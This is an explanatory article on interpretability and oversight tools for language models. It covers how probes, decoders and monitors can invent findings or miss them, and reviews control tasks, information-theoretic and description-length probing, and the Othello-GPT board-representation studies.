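# Limiting the capacity of AI oversight tools so that they cannot invent their findings

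## What it means for an oversight tool to invent a finding

Oversight of an AI model means checking what the model does and, where possible, what goes on inside it. Large language models produce far more text than people can read, and their internal states are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them, so overseers train other programs to do much of the reading. These oversight tools range from small classifiers to full language models that describe another model's internals in prose. A trained tool can reach an answer through its own computation, or from facts it absorbed in training, and then report that answer as a fact about the model it is examining. One remedy is to keep the tool weak, since a tool that can compute very little can add very little, but a weak tool may also miss things that are present in the model. Much of the argument over how weak a tool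 should be comes from researchers who looked for grammar inside language models, and it now applies to systems that AI companies run on live traffic.

The subject model is the model under examination. While it processes an input, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a tool that reads activations can take very little extra computation, because the subject model produces them anyway.

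A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the subject model on labelled examples, such as sentences in which a linguist has marked the nouns and verbs, saves the activations, and fits the classifier to the labels. The subject model stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and compares the total with a threshold. A nonlinear probe first passes the activation through one or more layers of a small neural network. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the property, but *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that it doesn't show whether the subject model uses that information.

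A decoder is a language model that takes in activations and describes their content in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that take in activations along with an ordinary question and answer the question in prose.

A monitor watches a model in use and flags inputs, outputs, reasoning or activations for review. It may be a probe or a second language model that reads the text. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, and the training process adjusts that model towards higher scores.

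### Invention and omission

A tool's capacity is how much it can compute and memorise, and how much knowledge it contains, apart from what it reads in the subject model. A tool with too much capacity can invent a finding, which means that the finding comes from the tool's own computation or knowledge but people take it as a fact about the subject model. If the tool has too little capacity, it fails to report some of what the subject model holds, which is called omission.

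A classifier can sort a camera's photographs into cats and dogs, but that does not mean the camera can tell them apart. John Hewitt makes this comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a post about his work with Percy Liang. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a version from neuroscience, usually called "decoding from the retina". Each stage of the visual system receives information only from the stage before it, so a strong enough decoder could extract from the retina anything that can be decoded at later stages. This does not mean that the retina recognises objects. The same reasoning applies to the layers of many neural networks. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if an activation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task given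 enough labelled examples.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain scan in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes an experiment that passed 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a well-known language model, with its weights set at random, and trained a simple probe to predict sentiment from the activations. The probe reached nontrivial accuracy on held-out sentences, even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about sentiment. Presumably the activations still carried traces of the words, and the probe learned from its labels which traces go with praise.

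Omission is harder to catch, because a failed search looks the same whether the thing is absent or the tool is too weak to find it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) describes a likely case. The researchers had language models play The Chameleon, a party game in which one player has to work out a secret word from the others' clues, and tried to read the word from the models' activations. To keep the tool simple, they compared each activation with the model's own vectors for the candidate words instead of using a more expressive probe. This method was less accurate than the models' own answers to a direct question. The tool therefore probably missed something, though a model may work out the word only when asked.

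### Two bits and a comparison

Suppose a subject model stores two independent bits, a and b, each as +1 or −1 in its own coordinate of an activation. One might record whether a user's request is risky, and the other whether the reply is a refusal. The label of interest is whether the bits differ, but the subject model never compares them.

A linear probe computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "differ" when s is above zero. Its scores for the two cases in which the bits agree, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), sum to 2c because the weights cancel. Its scores for the two cases in which the bits differ also sum to 2c. A perfect probe would need the first sum to be zero or less and the second to be above zero, which is impossible because the sums are equal. A linear probe can get three of the four cases right, for instance with s = a − b − 1.

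A network with one hidden layer of two units does not have this limitation. If one unit computes max(0, a − b) and the other computes max(0, b − a), their sum is 0 when the bits agree and 2 when they differ, so a threshold of 1 classifies every case correctly.

| a | b | Do they differ? | Linear score a − b − 1 | Sum of the two hidden units | The comparison, −ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | −1 | 0 | −1 |
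| +1 | −1 | yes | +1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −3 (wrong) | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The small network therefore "finds", with perfect accuracy, a comparison that the subject model never made. The small network computed the comparison in its own hidden layer.

If we change the subject model so that it does compare the bits and stores the result, −ab, in a third coordinate, a linear probe that puts all its weight on that coordinate gets four out of four. The small network also gets four out of four, as it did before the change. So only the linear probe's accuracy distinguishes a subject model that compares the bits from one that does not.

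A further change produces an omission. Suppose the subject model makes the comparison but multiplies the result by a random sign, r, before storing it, and keeps r in a fourth coordinate. A later layer could undo the flip by multiplying the two stored numbers. A linear probe cannot multiply them, so its best possible accuracy falls back to three in four, even though the subject model has made the comparison.

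Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran the version without a stored comparison, with a and b spread across 64 dimensions. Their trained linear probe scored 0.501 in balanced accuracy, about the same as chance, while a probe that could also multiply coordinates scored 1.000. The linear probe fell short of the theoretical three in four because of how it was fitted. Under logistic regression, the usual method, the four cases pull the weights in opposite directions and cancel out, so the probe favors neither answer.

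Researchers don't know in advance which comparisons a real subject model makes, so they need another way to check whether the model or the oversight tool computed a finding. Sobotka and colleagues also used linear probes in their other games, including simple two-player games in which the model had to infer things about its opponent. They then trained a linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, without the model's activations. It performed nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. For the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium (strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), it stayed near chance. Both are nonlinear functions of the information in the prompt, so a linear probe that reads them from the activations must be relying on computation done by the subject model.

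Whether the small network invented its finding in the original example depends on what it means for a model to "have" information. The activation contains a and b, so anybody who reads it can tell whether the two differ. In information-theoretic terms, it carries the full one bit about the label, and the linear probe underestimated this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a similar argument by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a model has about a property. They are right if "has" covers everything that somebody could work out from the activation. But by that standard the input text usually contains at least as much information as the activation, so there would be little reason to examine the model's internals. Overseers mostly want to know what the subject model itself has worked out, and the small network's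 answer to that question is an invention.

### Why less of one error tends to mean more of the other

A nonlinear probe can apply every rule that a linear probe can, and others besides. The additional rules give it more ways to read what the subject model stored in an awkward form, but also more ways to compute what the model never stored. Going back to a linear probe removes both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point in statistical terms: when several explanations fit the data equally well, the chance of choosing a spurious one grows with the number of candidates, and restricting the candidates is one remedy. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) treats probe design as a trade-off between low complexity and high accuracy.

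This trade-off is only a tendency, however, and extra capacity may not improve detection. Lee and Kondor tested probes for whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which is the two-bit problem again, with one bit at each word. In the largest of three small Pythia language models, a linear rule over both words' features had an AUROC of 0.755, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule built around a single product reached 0.955. A rule with every possible product reached only 0.872, because it had so many coefficients that it fitted chance patterns in its training data. These scores don't show whether Pythia itself multiplies the two features, and the product may well exist only in the probe.

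Comparisons such as the one Sobotka and colleagues ran can lower the risk of invention without weakening the tool. Control tasks can also do this by giving the probe random labels that it can predict correctly only by memorising them.

### Ways to limit a tool

The two-bit example limits the kind of function the tool may compute. Tools are usually limited to weighted sums, often justified as imitating what the next layer of the subject model could easily pick up. Ivanova and colleagues object that most layers are nonlinear, so the imitation is rough. Lee and Kondor offer a different justification, that a probe family should not depend on a model's coordinates, because models with identical outputs can hold the same information in stretched, rotated or shifted coordinates. They prove that the only families that meet this condition with a finite number of coefficients are polynomials up to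 some fixed degree, with linear probes as degree one.

A designer can also cut the number of trained parameters or the amount of training data. This differs from limiting the probe's form, because even a linear probe over an activation of 4,000 numbers can fit almost any labels on 4,000 examples, including random ones. Belinkov describes a softer alternative from Voita and Titov, which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels given the activations, and so penalizes complicated probes without setting a cap. Some methods train nothing and infer sentence structure from the distances between word vectors.

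The tool's own knowledge also adds to its capacity. A linear probe starts with no knowledge, while a decoder built on a language model starts with a great deal. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that a decoder that has knowledge the subject model lacks will fill in answers from its own memory.

Oversight tools also differ in their inputs. A tool may receive activations from one layer or several, from one token or fifty, and with or without the input text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked a decoder why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when the decoder received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received the last fifty. The risk is that more activations also make it easier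 for the decoder to reconstruct the input text and answer from that, a shortcut known as text inversion.

Finally, a designer can limit how much information the tool outputs. A probe that returns only yes or no cannot add invented details, whereas a decoder that writes a paragraph can get every detail wrong. But the decoder can also report something that nobody thought to ask about.

These limits are independent. For example, a linear probe can still have millions of training examples and a view of every layer, and a decoder with a language model's full knowledge may see only a single vector. Calling a tool "weak" or "strong" therefore means little unless we say in which respect. People who build probes have mostly restricted the probes' form and size, while for decoders the pressing questions are how much they know, what input they receive and how long their reports can be.

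### Two purposes

How much this matters depends on what the tool is for. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the research goal should determine how expressive a probe may be. They see no need for a limit if the question is only whether a property can be predicted from the activations, but they say a limit needs a stated reason if the question is what the rest of the network could readily use.

Oversight can likewise have two different goals, learning what the subject model contains or catching bad behaviour by any means. For the first goal, invention is always a fault, because an invented finding is a false statement about the model even if it predicts the labels well.

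An invented finding often does no harm when the aim is to catch bad behaviour. Lee and Kondor built a monitor for mismatches between request and reply, where the model either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. This is the two-bit comparison again, and a linear rule scored 0.906 while a rule with a product scored 0.976. A company that wants to stop harmful replies has no reason to care whether the subject model made the comparison itself. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, working on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, accordingly judged their designs by error rate and running cost, and added hidden layers and attention wherever these helped.

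Invention becomes a fault in a monitor when its flag makes a claim about the model's state. A flag such as "This request asks for malware" can be true however the monitor arrived at it. But if a monitor flags "This model intends to deceive" after guessing from the tone of the text, it gives its operators an unsupported reason to retrain or withdraw the model. Barez and colleagues similarly count early detection and triage among the proper uses of probes, and judging a model's alignment from probe results among the improper ones.

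## Probes tested on random labels

By 2019, researchers could train probes to accurately read parts of speech and sentence structure from a language model's activations, and they often took this as evidence that the model had learned grammar from raw text. But a probe is trained on text that linguists have labelled, so it might learn the grammar from those labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang of Stanford University tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving the same probes a second task, with random labels that no language model could have learned.

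### How a control task works

In part-of-speech tagging, the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, so "table" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. They drew tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the mix of tags was roughly the same in both tasks. ELMo, the model they probed, had finished training before they drew the tags, so its activations could not contain them. A probe could do well only by identifying the word from its activation and applying the tag memorised for that word.

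Each word keeps the same random tag wherever it occurs, so the tags a probe memorises in training are also correct in new sentences. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and an ordinary test on held-out data would show that the probe had only memorised. Memorising words also works on the real task, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The best possible score on the control task is the share of test words that also occurred in the training text, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

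The second real task was to find each word's parent in a dependency tree, a diagram that links every word except one to the word it depends on (a subject to its verb, for example). The answer is a position in the sentence rather than a tag from a fixed list, so Hewitt and Liang made random labels by drawing one of three rules for each word: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

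Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high selectivity does well on grammar and badly on random labels.

### Linear and multi-layer probes

ELMo is a language model from 2018. Hewitt and Liang took activations from the first of its two context-sensitive layers and trained the probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled text with almost 40,000 training sentences. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. For the dependency task, the simplest probe was bilinear, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. They then looked for settings that raised selectivity without losing much accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points, and differences of 0.1 come from rounding.

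| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, tuned probe | Selectivity, tuned probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 33.0 |
| Tagging | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| Tagging | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 | 7.9 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 | 6.2 |
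| Dependencies | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 | 3.0 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised tagging accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones. The small gain on real tags is therefore poor evidence that the network found anything in ELMo that the linear probe missed. On dependencies, the one-layer network did slightly better on the random rules than on real grammar, but it also beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real task. It lost that lead after tuning, but the two-layer network still beat the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear function cannot extract, so a researcher who used only the most selective probe would miss it.

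A high score on the control task shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers to the real task. To look for signs that this ability affected the results, Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten networks. The networks were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but worse at names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where they often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the networks detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined the two, which a linear probe does less easily.

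### Which limits raised selectivity

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was the most effective limit for tagging. The one-layer network lost only 0.1 points of accuracy and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6, so the real task needed very few of the original units. Cutting the training data to 10% or 1% of the sentences also helped on tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate tag for each word. On dependencies, cutting the training data reduced accuracy too much, and a penalty on large weights worked better, though only at some strengths.

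Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, and it mostly failed. At a rate of 40%, it lowered the selectivity of both tagging networks, to 4.1 and 3.4, but raised the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early did little for tagging but helped the networks on dependencies. Researchers normally use both methods to close the gap between training and test accuracy. Memorised word tags don't produce this gap because they are also correct on the test sentences, so a probe can have a small gap and still have ample capacity to memorise.

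### Two layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so it may be easier to identify the word from it, and the probe may use the word's identity to guess the tag. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt says the result doesn't confirm this explanation and only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

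Selectivity also distinguished ELMo from an untrained network, although accuracy alone would suggest that training had achieved nothing. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.1% on the untrained network's activations and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo. The probe could therefore rely less on word identity in ELMo and must have used other information there.

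### How much a linear probe can fit

The linear probe was the most selective for tagging, but it still got 71.2% of the random tags right. Restricting a probe to weighted sums does little to prevent memorising when activation vectors have many dimensions.

Suppose each activation has d numbers and a researcher has d + 1 of them, x₁ to x_{d+1}, in general position. For this many points, that means that no flat surface of fewer than d dimensions contains them all (in a plane, three points that do not lie on one line). Give each point any label yᵢ, either +1 or −1. A linear probe with weights w and a constant c fits all the labels if

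w · xᵢ + c = yᵢ for every i from 1 to d + 1.

These are d + 1 linear equations with d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and the constant). Because the points are in general position, the equations are independent and have exactly one solution, whatever the labels are. The resulting score has the right sign at every point. For more than two classes, one can solve a separate set of equations for each class and pick the class with the highest score.

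Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open model, has activations of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on one of its layers can therefore perfectly fit all 2⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible labellings of 4,097 activations in general position. For any 4,098 activations, there is at least one labelling that no linear probe can fit. In two dimensions the limit is three points, which is why a linear probe could fail on the four cases of the two-bit example.

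Even past this limit, a linear probe can often fit random labels. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the binary labellings of N points in general position in d dimensions that a linear classifier with a constant term can fit. The number is 2 × Σ C(N − 1, k), where k runs from 0 to d and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When N is 2(d + 1), this is exactly half of all labellings. A linear probe in 4,096 dimensions therefore has an even chance of perfectly fitting random labels on 8,194 activations.

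A perfect fit to a few thousand training examples is therefore not evidence that a probe has found anything. Testing on held-out data solves this problem when each example has its own random label, because the probe will fail on new examples, but not when the labels are tied to a recurring feature such as word identity. The Penn Treebank's 950,028 training words are far too many for a linear probe to fit them all using ELMo's activations, which have 1,024 numbers each. The probe still got most of the random tags right in new sentences, presumably because a few common words make up much of any text.

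### The reply from information theory

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the idea that researchers should limit the capacity of their probes. Probing is commonly described as a way to find out how much information activations carry about some property, and they took this description literally.

Let T be a word's tag, S the sentence and R the activation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the tag when nothing else is known, and H(T | R) is the number still needed when R is known. The mutual information between the two is

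I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. If q is the probe, its average loss in bits on new data, H_q(T | R), can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error. It follows that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

The difference between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value but can't push it past that value. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. Strictly, this is the probe with the lowest loss, which is usually also among the most accurate.

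The second step is the data-processing inequality, which states that processing cannot add information about a label that the input lacks. The subject model computes R from S, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).

If the model also gives every word in every sentence a different activation, one can in principle recover the sentence from the activation. The inequality then holds in the other direction too, so the two quantities are equal. This assumption is mild, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences. An unlimited probe would therefore measure how well the text determines the tags, and it would give the same result for every model that keeps its inputs distinct, including an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and write that a perfect probe provides insights about language and none about the activations.

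They also object to control tasks themselves. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label, and the most common label for unknown words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although a large part of learning a language is learning the properties of individual words. The random task also removes ambiguity, since "love" must be either always a noun or always a verb.

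"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares BERT's activations with a baseline that keeps only the word, instead of using random labels. It uses the strongest networks that could be trained to estimate how many bits of uncertainty about the labels remain given each representation, in eleven languages. On part-of-speech tagging, BERT did better than context-free fastText word vectors in only five of the languages. On dependency labels it did better in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was only 12% of the total entropy.

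In Turkish, BERT's activations left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, and fastText left 0.23. With perfect probes, BERT could not leave more uncertainty than fastText, because a contextual activation also reveals which word it came from. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. The theory therefore applies to perfect probes, which nobody has, and with real probes the form of the information matters as well as the amount. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a more rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" than the number of layers in a probe.

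Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction in the same terms. Rearranging the formulas above gives

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where KL is the divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. A probe can thus have a low loss either because the activations are informative or because the probe fits them well. This is a fair warning against comparing two models by raw loss, but it doesn't show whether the subject model or the probe combined the information.

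Zhu and Rudzicz also show that, in the ideal case, random labels and randomised activations have the same measurement error apart from constants. They report that the two methods agree closely in practice, over more than 10,000 probe settings, but the rank correlations are only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These are similar to the correlations between accuracy and loss within each method, so the choice between the two controls probably matters less than the choice between accuracy and loss.

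### Counting the cost of the probe

One way to measure ease of extraction is to penalize the probe for its complexity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, describe this as a communication problem. Alice has the activations x₁ to xₙ and their labels y₁ to yₙ, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. But Bob does not have the probe at first, so the total must include the bits needed to get it to him.

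The online code avoids sending the probe at all. Alice splits the labels into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. She sends the first block with no compression, at log₂ K bits for each label if there are K classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, Alice uses hers to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

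L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well will have sent most of the labels at a high price.

Alice can also send the probe's weights explicitly, using what Voita and Titov call a variational code:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here α is a distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, which is smaller when the probe still works with only rough values for them. The second is the average number of bits needed to send the labels.

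Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using the two-layer network that had shown low selectivity. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was 93.7% for real tags and 96.3% for random ones, so selectivity was negative. The variational code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. On the first context-sensitive layer, the lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits, compared with more than 5,000 without compression. The training method also pruned unneeded units from the probe. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

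These results varied little with the details of the probe. Across ten network sizes, accuracy on the word vectors gave the wrong order in eight, while code length gave the right order in all ten. Code length is also relevant to the disagreement about ELMo's layers. Real tags took fewer bits to send from the first layer than from the second (85 kilobits against 103), but so did random ones (470 against 612). Parts of speech and word identity both seem to be easier to read from the first layer. This fits Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about word identity, and gives no reason to think that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

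Measuring description length still requires a choice of capacity, because Alice and Bob must agree on a type of probe and a way to train it. The ten settings were all networks with one or two hidden layers. A comparison that such a network makes easily will have a short description length even if the subject model never made it.

### Information that a limited reader can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues included limits on the observer's computing power in their definition of information. Their motivating example is an encrypted message. By the standard definition, the message carries a lot of information about the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it, but an opponent who can't break the code learns nothing about them.

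Choose a family V of predictors that a reader is able to use. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss without X. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' conclusions follow. With suitable restrictions on V, it becomes R², the share of variance explained in ordinary regression. Between these extremes, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a message adds usable information, and a subject model can also add information that a linear reader can use. In the two-bit example, the usable information for linear readers fitted by logistic regression rises from 0 bits to 1 bit when the model stores its comparison.

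This answers the objection that an activation can hold nothing new, because it can hold information that is new to a limited reader. The amount of that information partly measures what the subject model has done to the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which counts only the information a reader can use beyond what some other variable provides. If that variable is the input text, this is similar to the check that Sobotka and colleagues ran on their game-playing models by training the same kind of linear predictor on the raw contents of the prompt.

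The definition does not specify how to choose V. For oversight, a natural choice would be the functions that the rest of the subject model can compute, but nobody has a simple description of those. In practice, researchers choose linear functions or small networks and report the result relative to that choice.

### What the dispute leaves standing

Mutual information gives no reason to prefer a weak probe. Description length and usable information, the two measures that do account for capacity, both depend on the chosen class of probes. A claim that a model "encodes" a property is therefore incomplete unless the class of probe is specified. Both sides agree that accuracy alone is not enough and that probing needs a baseline.

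Selectivity is still useful as a warning, but it covers only one kind of capacity. The control task measures how well a probe can memorise a label for each word, not how well it can combine two features into a third. A probe with two hidden units has little room to memorise labels for thousands of words, so it could be highly selective. But in the two-bit example, a probe with two hidden units could still compute the comparison itself.

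### Random labels in 2026

Researchers still use the control, sometimes in a changed form. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions in activation space that make a model do a task. To get one for naming capitals, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. Adding this vector to the activations for a new country should make the model answer with its capital.

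Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models and checked whether the right answer could already be read from the activations before the function vector was added. The simplest readout was the logit lens, which needs no training because it passes an intermediate activation through the model's output layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the function vector worked, but at every layer the logit lens put the right answer among its top ten words less than 10% of the time.

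A probe with two layers of weights recovered the answer in 5 of these 10 cases. The clearest case was a version of Gemma 2 giving a word's first letter. The logit lens had the right letter in its top ten 8% of the time, and the probe 91% of the time. An identical probe trained on shuffled labels reached 35%, because there are few letters to choose from.

On another task, naming an object's usual colour, the probe looked successful in all six models, with the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time. But the probes with shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%, so without this control Nadaf would have wrongly counted six successes. There are so few common colours that a list of the most frequent ones nearly always includes the right answer, whatever the object.

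This control detects a different shortcut from the original. Nadaf tested the probes only on inputs absent from their training data, so memorised labels could not help them, but they could still exploit how often each answer occurs. The control does not settle whether a signal exists in three of the five cases that Nadaf lists as invisible to every decoder. Those three come from the colour task, where a top-ten score could hardly have revealed a signal, so they are better described as untested. In one Llama model, the probe read capitals best from layer 2 of 32. The capital may already have been present there, or the probe may have worked out part of the answer from the country's name. The control cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the probe would beat shuffled labels either way.

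Extra capacity helps when a probe finds nothing, because a stronger probe's failure is better evidence of absence than a weaker one's. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers and write the result one digit at a time, starting with the units. Just before the answer, linear probes could read the units digit but were near chance on the other two. Nonlinear probes showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the models had already computed those two digits in a form that a linear probe can't read. Baeumel and colleagues still caution that probes measure what is decodable and can't establish absence.

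Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, had to check whether the probe could detect anything. The subject model, Gemma-4-31B, read a description of a network of paths and chose one of two first moves. The probe was meant to identify a later point on the path the model did not choose. On 293 matched pairs of problems, it was right on both members of a pair only 2% of the time, about the same as guessing. A baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

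Further checks showed that the probe could not identify even the points that the prompt explicitly named in connection with the chosen move. Sion had represented the candidate answers by word vectors without context, which the probe could not match to the activations. With context-sensitive vectors, the probe identified the unchosen point in both members of a pair up to 69% of the time. But each problem had only two points at that depth, one on each path, so the probe could have identified the chosen point and then picked the other. A control that did this scored 82%. The new vectors had fixed the earlier failure, but they also made it possible for the probe to report an unchosen point that was not in the activations.

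Sion then redesigned the problems so that the model's choice no longer revealed the answer, and added a positive control, a test that a working probe should pass. The new probe scored 47.9% on the main question, where guessing gives 50%. It scored only 39.9% on the positive control, well below the 80% threshold Sion had set in advance, so the result was inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, the score on the positive control rose to 88.6%. The probe's accuracy in predicting how a path continued was 75.6% for the chosen path and 52.1% for the unchosen path, the latter not distinguishable from guessing. This is evidence against a signal that this probe could detect, but Gemma may still represent the unchosen path in another form.

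## Reading the board in a model that plays Othello

A probe can also miss something because its labels describe the wrong property. This happened with a small language model trained on Othello games, where researchers can calculate exactly what a correct probe should find.

Othello is a board game for two players, black and white, on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc stays on its square for the rest of the game but can change colour many times, so working out the current board means replaying the game.

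Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules or board, only a list of squares in the order of play, and trained it only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another network, trained without any games that started with one particular opening move out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

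### Black and white

Li and colleagues then trained probes on the activations to classify each square as empty, black or white. They used linear probes and probes with one hidden layer, and ran both kinds on the trained network and an untrained copy. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the eight layers. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

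| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

Training the network made little difference to the linear probe's accuracy. On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe did almost as badly as the linear one, so it could not replay a game from whatever traces of the moves that network preserved. On the trained network, it got nearly every square right. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, and that the representation is nonlinear in an essential way.

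The comparison with an untrained network rules out a probe that computes the board state entirely by itself, but not one that computes only the last step. Training might have given the network simpler features, stored linearly, which the probe then combined into black and white. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted this in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, who thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

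### Mine and yours

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a single neuron that suggested the answer. The neuron seemed to respond when square D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when D1 was black and E2 was white on even-numbered moves. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc belonging to the player about to move.

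Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move. At the best layer, a linear probe with these labels was 99.6% accurate. With black and white labels, a linear probe reached 75.0% and a nonlinear one 98.7%.

The two-bit example explains the linear probe's failure. Let a be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let b be +1 when an occupied square holds a disc of the player to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's. The disc is black exactly when a and b are equal, so telling black from white requires comparing them, which a linear probe can't do. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe made this comparison. The linear probe's score also fits this explanation, since about 53% of squares are empty and a probe that recognised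 every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

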